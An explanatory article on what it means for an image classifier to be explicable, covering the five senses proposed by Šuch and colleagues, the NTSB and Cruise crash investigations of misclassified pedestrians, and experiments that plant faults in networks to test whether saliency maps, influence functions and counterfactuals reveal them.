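# What it means for a classifier to be explicable: explaining errors, narrowing to two classes, repair, training randomness and sureness

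## The five senses in which a classifier can be called explicable

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or photographs of clothes into shirts, coats and bags. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are large formulas with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. Even a small network for pictures of clothes can have 1.2 million weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network classified a particular shirt as a coat. Explicability is the general name for whatever would make such decisions understandable.

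People want different things from an explicable classifier. An accident investigator wants the cause of one failure, a developer wants to know which part to fix, and a doctor may only want to know how far to rely on the answer. *Pairwise coupling of convolutional neural networks for better explicability of classification systems* (Šuch, Tinajová and colleagues, 2019) describes five senses of explicability, each motivated by a practical case, and tests four of them on image classifiers.

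### How a classifier arrives at an answer

They tested on Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of product images from the online clothing retailer Zalando. To build it, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017, *Fashion-MNIST*) converted front-view catalogue photographs of 70,000 products to greyscale and shrank them to 28 by 28 pixels. The 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images are split evenly among ten classes: t-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. Zalando's fashion experts gave each product a single "silhouette code", which a separate team reviewed, and the labels come from these codes. A garment somewhere between a t-shirt and a shirt is therefore labelled as one or the other, even though the small image has lost much of the detail that might distinguish them.

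A training run starts with random weights. The software feeds the network a small batch of training images, compares its outputs with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces a numerical penalty for error. It repeats this over the whole training set several times (twelve, in the Slovak experiments). The order of the images is also random, and many networks use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. A computer draws all these choices from a pseudo-random sequence, and the number that starts the sequence is called the random seed. A different seed produces a network with different weights and, for some images, different answers. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues ran each of their benchmark methods five times on reshuffled data and reported the average accuracy. Šuch and colleagues trained 32 copies of their ordinary ten-class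 network, which was the baseline for all their comparisons.

The last layer of such a network produces one raw score $z_i$ for each class. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting list, one probability per class, is the posterior, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training uses probabilities because a penalty computed from them changes smoothly as the weights change, so the training procedure can use it to calculate which way to adjust the weights. A penalty based only on whether the prediction was right or wrong would not provide that direction. Softmax makes the ten probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows. Even a photograph of a dog receives ten clothing probabilities, and the list has no entry for "none of these".

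To see where a trained network goes wrong, developers run it on the test images and make a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The matrix shows which classes the network confuses, but not why. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, which adds up to 9,202 of 10,000 images for one of the base networks of Šuch and colleagues. That network recognised 987 of the 1,000 trousers but only 781 of the 1,000 shirts. It mistook 91 shirts for t-shirts and 86 t-shirts for shirts, so one of the 45 possible pairs of classes accounts for 177 of its 798 errors.

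### Five demands and the cases behind them

The preprint opens with a death in Arizona involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. After such an event, the public, the manufacturer and the courts want to know why the system misjudged what was in front of it, and ideally the root cause. Šuch and colleagues called this requirement post-hoc explicability, meaning that investigators can find the cause of a particular wrong prediction afterwards.

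In most of the literature, a post-hoc explanation is one extracted from an already trained, opaque model, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) use "post-hoc rationalisation" for accounts that come from outside the decision process, and warn that these may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault. A method can therefore produce a post-hoc explanation in the usual sense without helping the crash investigator find the fault.

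Explicability in development concerns the time before anything has gone badly wrong. A system has this property if a developer can correct an observed weakness by a local change, without retraining the whole. For example, a developer may see in the confusion matrix that a classifier has trouble with shirts and t-shirts, and want to fix only that. Retraining a large network is expensive and may not help, and there is no obvious component to replace, because it is next to impossible to find the subset of weights that produces a given kind of error. Šuch and colleagues therefore looked for this property in systems with separable parts. They trained a small network for every pair of classes, 45 in all, and merged the two-class answers into one posterior using a mathematical rule of a kind known as pairwise coupling. If shirts and t-shirts cause trouble, the developer can replace the one network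 that tells them apart without having to understand why it failed.

Suppose a physician reads a scan with the help of a classifier. The classifier indicates one disease, the physician suspects another, and both are confident that it must be one of the two. The physician now needs the best available estimate of which one it is, and an ordinary classifier can only provide this by rescaling its probabilities. If the posterior gives 0.5 to the first disease, 0.3 to the second and 0.2 to everything else, dropping the rest leaves 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625, for the first. Rescaling adds no new information and leaves the ratio between the two diseases unchanged. Šuch and colleagues call this rescaled prediction the IIA restriction, after "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the principle in choice theory that removing other options should not change the preference between those that remain.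 A specialist network trained only to separate these two diseases might use the image differently and do better.

A system has pairwise explicability if its two-class predictions are in fact more accurate than the rescaled ones. The preprint's wording is looser and requires only that an improvement be "possible". Under that definition, almost any system with separate two-class parts would qualify, including one whose parts perform worse than the base network.

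In the fourth sense, a system is explicable if it shows how much its prediction would vary over repeated training. This is called likelihood randomness explicability, or randomness explicability for short. Suppose a user receives the answer "shirt, 95 per cent" and acts on it, without being told that the same network, trained again from another seed, might have answered "t-shirt". The 95 per cent does not cover this possibility, because it is the output of one set of weights and contains nothing about the other sets that training could have produced. Specialists know this but seldom tell users, mainly because measuring the effect would mean training many networks, and a large one can take weeks to train.

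Finally, sureness explicability applies to systems that can decline to answer. Šuch and colleagues took the idea from abstaining classifiers, which have one extra outcome besides the known classes, and described this behaviour as "very human-like". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a bird species classifier. It might abstain because the image shows an apple, which is outside its domain, or because the image shows a bird but is too blurred to identify it. A signal that detects the apple may not detect the blurred bird. The preprint's experiment tested the first kind of case by presenting handwritten digits to a system trained only on clothes.

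Šuch and colleagues defined the senses in prose but set no threshold for meeting any of them. For each sense, the final column of the table gives an observation that could show a classifier does not meet it.

| Sense | Question it answers | Who asks | When | What would show that a system has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explicability | Why did the system get this input wrong? | Accident investigator, court, manufacturer | After a failure | Investigators name a cause, and the error disappears when they remove that cause |
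| Pairwise explicability | Which of these two classes is it? | Physician or other expert who has ruled out the rest | While weighing a prediction | On test images of the two classes, the system is right more often than its rescaled multi-class posterior |
| Explicability in development | Can this weakness be mended without starting again? | Developer | Before release, or between releases | A change to one part lowers the error on new test images, with the other parts left as they were |
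| Randomness explicability | Would another training run have given another answer? | Person relying on a single prediction | Together with the prediction | The spread that the system reports matches the spread among networks actually trained again |
| Sureness explicability | Should the system answer at all? | User or operator | Before anyone acts on the prediction | The signal separates inputs that the system can handle from foreign or hopeless ones |

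A classifier can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, anyone with enough computing power can train a hundred copies of an ordinary network and report how much they disagree. This fully explains the effect of training randomness, but the shirt problem remains as hard to repair as before, and it now has to be repaired in all hundred copies.

Post-hoc explicability has the most serious motivating case of the five senses but the least evidence from its own proponents. The preprint's introduction lists it first, yet the abstract omits it and it has no experiment of its own. It comes up again only once, in a remark on two rules for merging the two-class answers. Šuch and colleagues judged one rule "more post-hoc explicable" because a wrong prediction under that rule probably goes back to a single two-class network. They inferred this from how the rules behaved on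 one picture of a t-shirt. They did not collect errors with known causes and check whether anyone could find those causes, which the definition would seem to require.

### From explicability to explainability

A journal version, *Pairwise Coupling of Convolutional Neural Networks for the Better Explainability* (2025), appeared in *Applied Sciences* six years later. It replaced "explicability" with "explainability", but the underlying position did not change. In the published reviews, one reviewer asked Šuch, Tarábek and colleagues (2025) to clarify the difference between the two words. They replied that they had thought the words were synonyms in English, and they adopted "explainability" because it is more common in the field.

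The replacement was incomplete. "Post hoc explicability" remains in the introduction, now with two examples of possible analyses: finding the training images that prompted a prediction, or drawing a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced it. Both are standard techniques, but neither obviously identifies the root cause of a crash. The randomness sense changed more. Its section is still headed "Likelihood Randomness Explainability", but the introduction and most of the discussion call the property uncertainty quantification, the established name of a large field with its own methods. Šuch and colleagues removed sureness explicability along with its experiment, which they no longer thought sufficient. The same reviewer had also suggested a table of the different kinds of explicability. The researchers agreed that it was a good idea but left it out because they thought it was no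 longer necessary with one kind gone and the introduction rewritten.

Another exchange in the reviews shows how much this use of the word differs from the usual one. A reviewer wanted a comparison using Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing heatmaps. Šuch and colleagues first answered that Grad-CAM concerns other facets of interpretability, which their paper does not cover. They added a figure when the reviewer insisted. Many people in the field would have considered the heatmap, not the rest of the paper, to be the explanation.

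### Explicability as an ethical principle

The older word also has a sense in ethics. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) proposed explicability as a principle for AI, alongside the four familiar from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent statements of AI ethics, which contained 47 principles in total. They found that the four medical principles fitted surprisingly well, but again argued for adding explicability. Their sense of the word covers both intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI (2019) also named explicability as one of the four ethical principles in its guidelines for trustworthy AI.

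Critics argue that explicability does not belong beside the four older principles because it merely serves them. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* replies that ethical principles in medicine have always occupied a middle position between general moral norms and the needs of practice, and that an enabling principle such as explicability can occupy it too.

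The five technical senses bear only on the first of Floridi and Cowls's two questions. A classifier could have all five properties without anyone being accountable for what it did, and a company may accept full liability for a system that no one can repair or interpret. The two uses of the term are closest in the case of the crash, where the preprint mentions legal reasons for wanting a root cause. Floridi and Cowls would add that knowing whom to hold accountable requires an adequate understanding of why the outcome arose. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) applies another use, from robotics, to image classifiers, in which an error is explicable if a person would have expected it.

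### Whether all five are explanations

Several of these properties arguably explain nothing. Pairwise explicability is the clearest example, because its definition mentions only accuracy. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is right, from explanation accuracy, which is whether an account of how the system reached that judgement is right. A specialist network that raises the physician's chance of a correct diagnosis improves decision accuracy, but it provides no more reasons than the base network did.

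Much the same applies to randomness and sureness. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) write that explainability tries to provide reasons for a model's behaviour, while uncertainty helps people judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task. They want both, and call uncertainty a complementary form of transparency. Some participants consulted for *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) made the same distinction, and thought that clinicians should see a model's confidence alongside an explanation. On this view, the preprint gave a favourable label to properties that already had good names. The journal version moved some way towards this view by turning to "uncertainty quantification".

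It can also be argued that reporting doubt is a way of explaining. Phillips and colleagues themselves include "knowledge limits" among their four principles of explainable AI, and they describe the bird classifier's reply to the apple, that it can find no bird in the image, as both an answer and an explanation. The example makes the case look slightly stronger than it is, because that reply contains its own reason and a bare sureness score of 0.1 would not. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, go further. They study counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change to the input would have changed the answer, and they express the qualities of a good counterfactual in terms of uncertainty. One version of their method uses only uncertainty estimates. If that works, giving reasons and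 reporting doubt are less distinct than the objection requires.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the field has no consensus on what an explanation is, or on whether any kind of information could count as one. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 11 per cent formally defined what the method was meant to achieve. These figures are approximate, because a language model read the papers and agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of 25 spot checks. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. The five senses meet that standard reasonably well, and better than many methods that everyone accepts as explanations.

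The objection then becomes a question about how people use the output. If a spread of predictions leads a doctor to order a second scan, it has served part of the purpose of an explanation, even though it contains no reason. A heatmap that the doctor misreads has not served that purpose at all. Šuch and colleagues did not test any of their systems with users.

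## What an accident investigation could explain about a misclassification

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the car with one human operator in the driver's seat. Šuch and colleagues open their preprint with this death but do not discuss what went wrong. The preprint appeared in November 2019, the month the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators had the car's recorded data and Uber's cooperation, so the case is a good test of how far an official inquiry can explain a wrong label.

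### Six seconds of changing labels

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path and adjusted the car's speed and steering to avoid it. Investigators reconstructed this sequence from the car's log:

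| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
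| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar first detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

The wrong labels caused harm by affecting the paths that the software predicted. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the record of where it had been, and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally be expected to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the woman as a new object with no past movement, usually predicting that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build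 up, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. In both cases, it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The correct label would have helped, but only to a limited extent, because the software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

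At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an unknown, stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, it relabelled the object as a bicycle in the car's path, and the plan no longer worked. Avoiding a collision now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), the most that Uber allowed the software to apply. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash. At 0.2 seconds, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the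 woman at 39 mph.

### Why the car did not brake in time

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB therefore concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency; the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

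This statement of cause omits the misclassification, which appears in the findings as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and covered with other safeguards. The car already had one safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. However, a British research centre repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

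Uber made many changes before it resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator in each car, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

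All of this explains the accident at the level of the system. Given that the classifier will sometimes be wrong, it traces how the software, the operator and the company handled the errors. Uber could make all these repairs without knowing why the classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

### Why the classifier gave those labels

The NTSB never answered this second question. The only explanation for the wrong labels in its analysis chapter is that "object identification is a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system). This is true of every error any such system makes, so it does not explain this one.

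An earlier chapter gives a different reason: the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and its design did not allow for jaywalkers. That explains why the software did not predict that she would cross, but it does not explain the label well. According to the analysis chapter, the software could identify pedestrians and only lacked jaywalking as a possible goal for them. It also had a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have been pointless if it could not recognise them there. Her location may still have affected the classification, but neither NTSB document describes such a link.

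An explanation at the level of the network would identify what in the input or the training data produced the label "vehicle". Neither document describes the kind of model or how Uber trained it. The bicycle may have given the woman an unusual outline, or the training data may have included few people pushing bicycles. Darkness seems a less likely cause for most of the labels since, according to the log, they came from the lidar, which supplies its own light. To choose between these explanations, someone would have had to examine the training data, or run the same classifier on the recorded scene while changing one thing at a time. Researchers have also developed methods for explaining a network's output directly, but there is no sign that anyone used one here.

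The closest thing to an experiment was a test Uber ran at the investigators' request, using the sensor data from the crash and software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But this version included the changes to prediction and braking "as well as other changes", so we can't tell from the result which change corrected the label. Removing the braking delay is very unlikely to have done so. Post-hoc explicability requires a named cause, and the test showed only that the error no longer occurred.

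The NTSB also had to rely on Uber's account of the result. The group that produced the *Vehicle Automation Report* had three members: an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff and an adviser from Volvo. This arrangement gives investigators access to people who understand the software, but it leaves them dependent on the company for the evidence that a network-level explanation would need.

The report is also of limited use in court. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A court that needed to know why the label was wrong would have to get its own explanation.

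### What "other" meant to the rest of the system

The label "other" meant that the software had not identified an object. This resembled the signal that sureness explicability requires, but it helped nobody. The operator's tablet displayed nothing to draw her attention, and the planning software made a definite prediction that an unidentified object would not move, treating it as harmless unless it was already in the way. The switching between labels was another sign of doubt, but the software responded by deleting the history that could have revealed the woman's path.

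A car that brakes for every unidentified object will often brake for nothing, and other drivers may run into it. Uber's mistake was arguably to treat "unknown" as a description of how the object would behave. Uber could have programmed the car to slow moderately while the classification remained unsettled, which would have caused little disruption if the object had turned out to be harmless.

### A later crash with a different treatment of the unknown

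On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the root cause, and released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed a timeline from that analysis and a companion report by Cruise's lawyers.

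The taxi's software lost continuous track of the pedestrian two seconds before hitting her and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It still braked, because it detected occupied space ahead and treated the unidentified obstacle as a possible vulnerable road user. Uber's software did the opposite with an unknown object. The taxi braked too late to prevent the collision, but it could have avoided hitting her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

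The worse error came next, when the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. According to Cruise's recall notice, published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, whether the taxi stopped or pulled over depended partly on where the impact had occurred. Exponent attributed the mistake to a wrong estimate of the pedestrian's position, made partly because the taxi's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. This explanation goes deeper than any the NTSB gave for the labels in Tempe. It concerns a particular perception error, and engineers could test it by giving the software a clear view of the same area.

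The explanation of the lost label is no deeper than in Tempe. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman writes that the sensors showed the pedestrian but that the system "was not up to the tracking challenge", which restates the problem. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests remedies that would again work around the classifier, such as having a taxi that has hit a pedestrian wait for a remote operator's confirmation before it moves.

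Much of the effort after this crash went into establishing what Cruise had told officials. California's motor vehicle department had accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In the report that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, its lawyers describe reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people about those disclosures. They left the safety of the vehicles to engineers.

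### One crash in 50,000 trips

An accident report can establish a causal chain, as the Tempe report does well. The log has times for each change of label, each lost history and each wrong prediction, so a reader can check that they occurred in the right order and early enough to contribute to the crash. But one crash cannot show how often the same errors occur. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB writes in one chapter that operators "routinely" encountered jaywalkers, and in another that they did so "occasionally". It gives no count of these encounters or of the labels the software assigned in them.

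The right conclusion depends on the missing error rate. If the software mislabelled one jaywalker in five, the classifier was unfit for the road, and alert operators had presumably been making up for its errors. If it mislabelled one in 10,000, the classifier was fairly good and the lack of safeguards was the main problem. The crash could have happened in either case. Uber's records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents don't show which is right, because they would not include a mislabelled pedestrian whom the car did not hit.

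Evidence from a whole fleet can also show whether a repair worked. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a federal investigation covering nearly 2,900 robotaxis. Waymo had changed its software to stop the cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, but reports of such incidents continued, and regulators wanted to know whether the fix had worked. Uber ran its revised software on the crash that had prompted the revisions, which was a much easier test.

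## Experiments that test whether explanations find the cause of an error

By the time of the Tempe crash, researchers had published several methods for explaining a network's output. It is hard to judge from real accidents whether these methods work, because nobody knows the true cause of the wrong label and so nobody can compare an explanation with it. Experimenters therefore build a fault into a network on purpose, so that they know why it goes wrong and can check whether an explanation reveals the fault.

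### Four ways to explain one wrong answer

Suppose that a network trained on Fashion-MNIST classifies a shirt as a t-shirt.

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the picture. The usual kind of image network, a convolutional network, passes the picture through layers of small filters. The last of these layers outputs a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the raw score for "t-shirt" would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. It then adds up the grids, weighted by these amounts, and keeps only the positive part:

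$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is grid $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the average rate at which the t-shirt score changes with the values in that grid. The result might be a bright patch over the sleeves. A developer would then know where to look, but not what about the sleeves mattered.

LIME treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of the picture with random patches blanked out, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation.

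Influence functions concern the training data instead. They estimate how the penalty for getting this shirt wrong would change if a particular training image counted slightly more in training:

$$\text{influence}(i) = -\nabla L(\text{shirt})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(i)$$

$L$ is the penalty, $\nabla L$ lists how it changes with each weight, and $H$ is a matrix that accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. Images with a large positive influence made the error worse. If they are shirts mislabelled as t-shirts, the wrong labels may have caused the error.

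A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the picture that would have made the classifier answer "shirt". With images, the smallest change is often a scatter of pixel changes that are invisible to people and have nothing to do with clothes, so practical methods consider only realistic changes.

Different explanation methods may give different accounts of the same error. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) discusses two methods, LIME and SHAP. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so they can disagree even when both are faithful to the network. Methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME, can also explain the same picture differently on different runs.

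### Scrambled weights

The crudest way to plant a fault is to destroy what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

They ran this check on several networks, including a small one for Fashion-MNIST and Inception v3, a large network for photographs. Grad-CAM passed, as did plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network, failed because it produced almost the same map for a scrambled network as for a trained one. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together,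 also failed. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any trained network. However, on one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals after scrambling as those of the methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, still produced a map that clearly showed the shape of a handwritten digit. An analyst could easily have taken this map for a legitimate explanation.

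A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), confirmed that scrambling the weights changes the maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified, but found that the results depend on how the weights are scrambled. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a newer type of image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling. It concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The check does not support such a strong conclusion, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

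### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

Random weights are unlikely to cause a real misclassification. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced more realistic faults into a network that distinguishes birds from dogs. They pasted every training bird onto a sky and every training dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified scenes containing no animal with 97 per cent accuracy.

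They then tested 15 methods by comparing each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the background, on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with LIME at 0.59, and the other two scored below 0.1. They also compared the heatmaps with a more lenient ideal map, which weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the empty scene. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this comparison. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify the background fault. This is probably right for most of them, but the scores depend heavily on the choice of ideal map. VarGrad, for example, scored 0.075 against the strict map and 0.98 against the lenient one.

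The heatmaps were much less useful for finding mislabelled training data. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the labels and made two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained with the correct label for that image and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for all methods, so a developer looking at the map would have had little reason to suspect the label. This makes sense, because a heatmap describes the picture, and only the label was wrong. Influence functions are better suited to this fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) recounts a 2017 experiment in which Koh and Liang also flipped 10 per cent of the labels and showed that influence functions can help to uncover the altered examples.

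Another test gave networks pictures of a kind they had never been trained on. For a Fashion-MNIST garment, the gradient map from a network trained only on handwritten digits looked fairly similar (0.70) to the map from a network trained on clothes. A person mostly sees the garment's outline in both maps, although the two maps rank the pixels in unrelated orders.

### Faults the investigator does not know about

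In all these tests, the experimenters knew what the fault was and where it should appear, but a crash investigator does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each task, they gave the training images of one class an irrelevant mark: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They checked for the fault by adding the mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the marked class, and as clean if it assigned fewer than 10 per cent to that class.

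When an image contained the tag or the stripes, the heatmaps usually highlighted them, often even when the network did not use them. The table shows how closely plain gradient maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.

| Task | Faulty network, which relies on the tag | Clean network, which does not |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
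| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dog breeds, the clean network's maps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty network's. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

The study also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance. TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not the blur. Influence functions ranked more of the marked training images near the top for all three marks, but only if the investigator chose a test image with the same mark.

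Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reliably reveals a fault the investigator does not already suspect, and most participants in their user study did not reject the faulty networks. Their measurements for this case are less clear-cut than their conclusion. They compared a faulty network's maps of unmarked images with a clean network's, and the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four heatmap methods. The maps did differ, but maps from two clean networks trained separately might differ just as much.

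Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether explanations reveal faults caused by marks planted in training pictures. For each mark, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks on pictures of simple shapes, each from different starting weights. A separate classifier then learned to tell from an explanation alone whether it came from a faulty network. They tested this classifier on explanations from new networks, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. On one collection of shapes, it achieved at least 98 per cent with heatmaps, even for unmarked pictures from classes that had never carried the mark. On another collection, it achieved 72 to 83 per cent. According to Cardozo and colleagues, a person would see no obvious sign of the fault in many of these heatmaps.

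Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a fault that people cannot see. According to the paper's subtitle, some explanations may reveal "unknown" faults, but the experiment does not quite show this. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with exactly the fault in question, and anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for.

### From one error to a class of errors

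Most of these explanations concern a single prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) tested whether an explanation of one error also applies to others. They used classifiers that diagnose problems in supercomputers from hundreds of measurements recorded over time, such as memory use and network traffic.

To explain a wrong diagnosis, their method finds a similar training example from the correct class and copies over as few of its measurements as possible until the diagnosis changes. Formally, it looks for the altered sample $x'$ that minimises

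$$\big(1 - f_c(x')\big)^2 + \lambda\, n$$

where $f_c(x')$ is the probability of the correct class, $n$ is the number of measurements swapped, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of each swap. The replacement data come from a real run of the machine, which avoids the meaningless changes that trouble counterfactuals for images. Most explanations involved only one or two measurements, out of 839 in the main data set.

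The classifier confused three of the conditions with one another. Ates and colleagues applied the swaps from one misdiagnosed sample's explanation to other samples with the same true class and the same wrong diagnosis. On average, this corrected over 40 per cent of those errors. For one type of confusion, the explanation for any one error corrected all the others.

Several things limit what this figure shows. The classifier was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), not a neural network. The swaps changed the inputs but did not repair the classifier. Data copied from a genuine example of the correct class also tends to push any sample towards that class, whatever caused the error. A comparison with randomly chosen swaps would have shown how much of the 40 per cent came from this effect, but the researchers did not report one.

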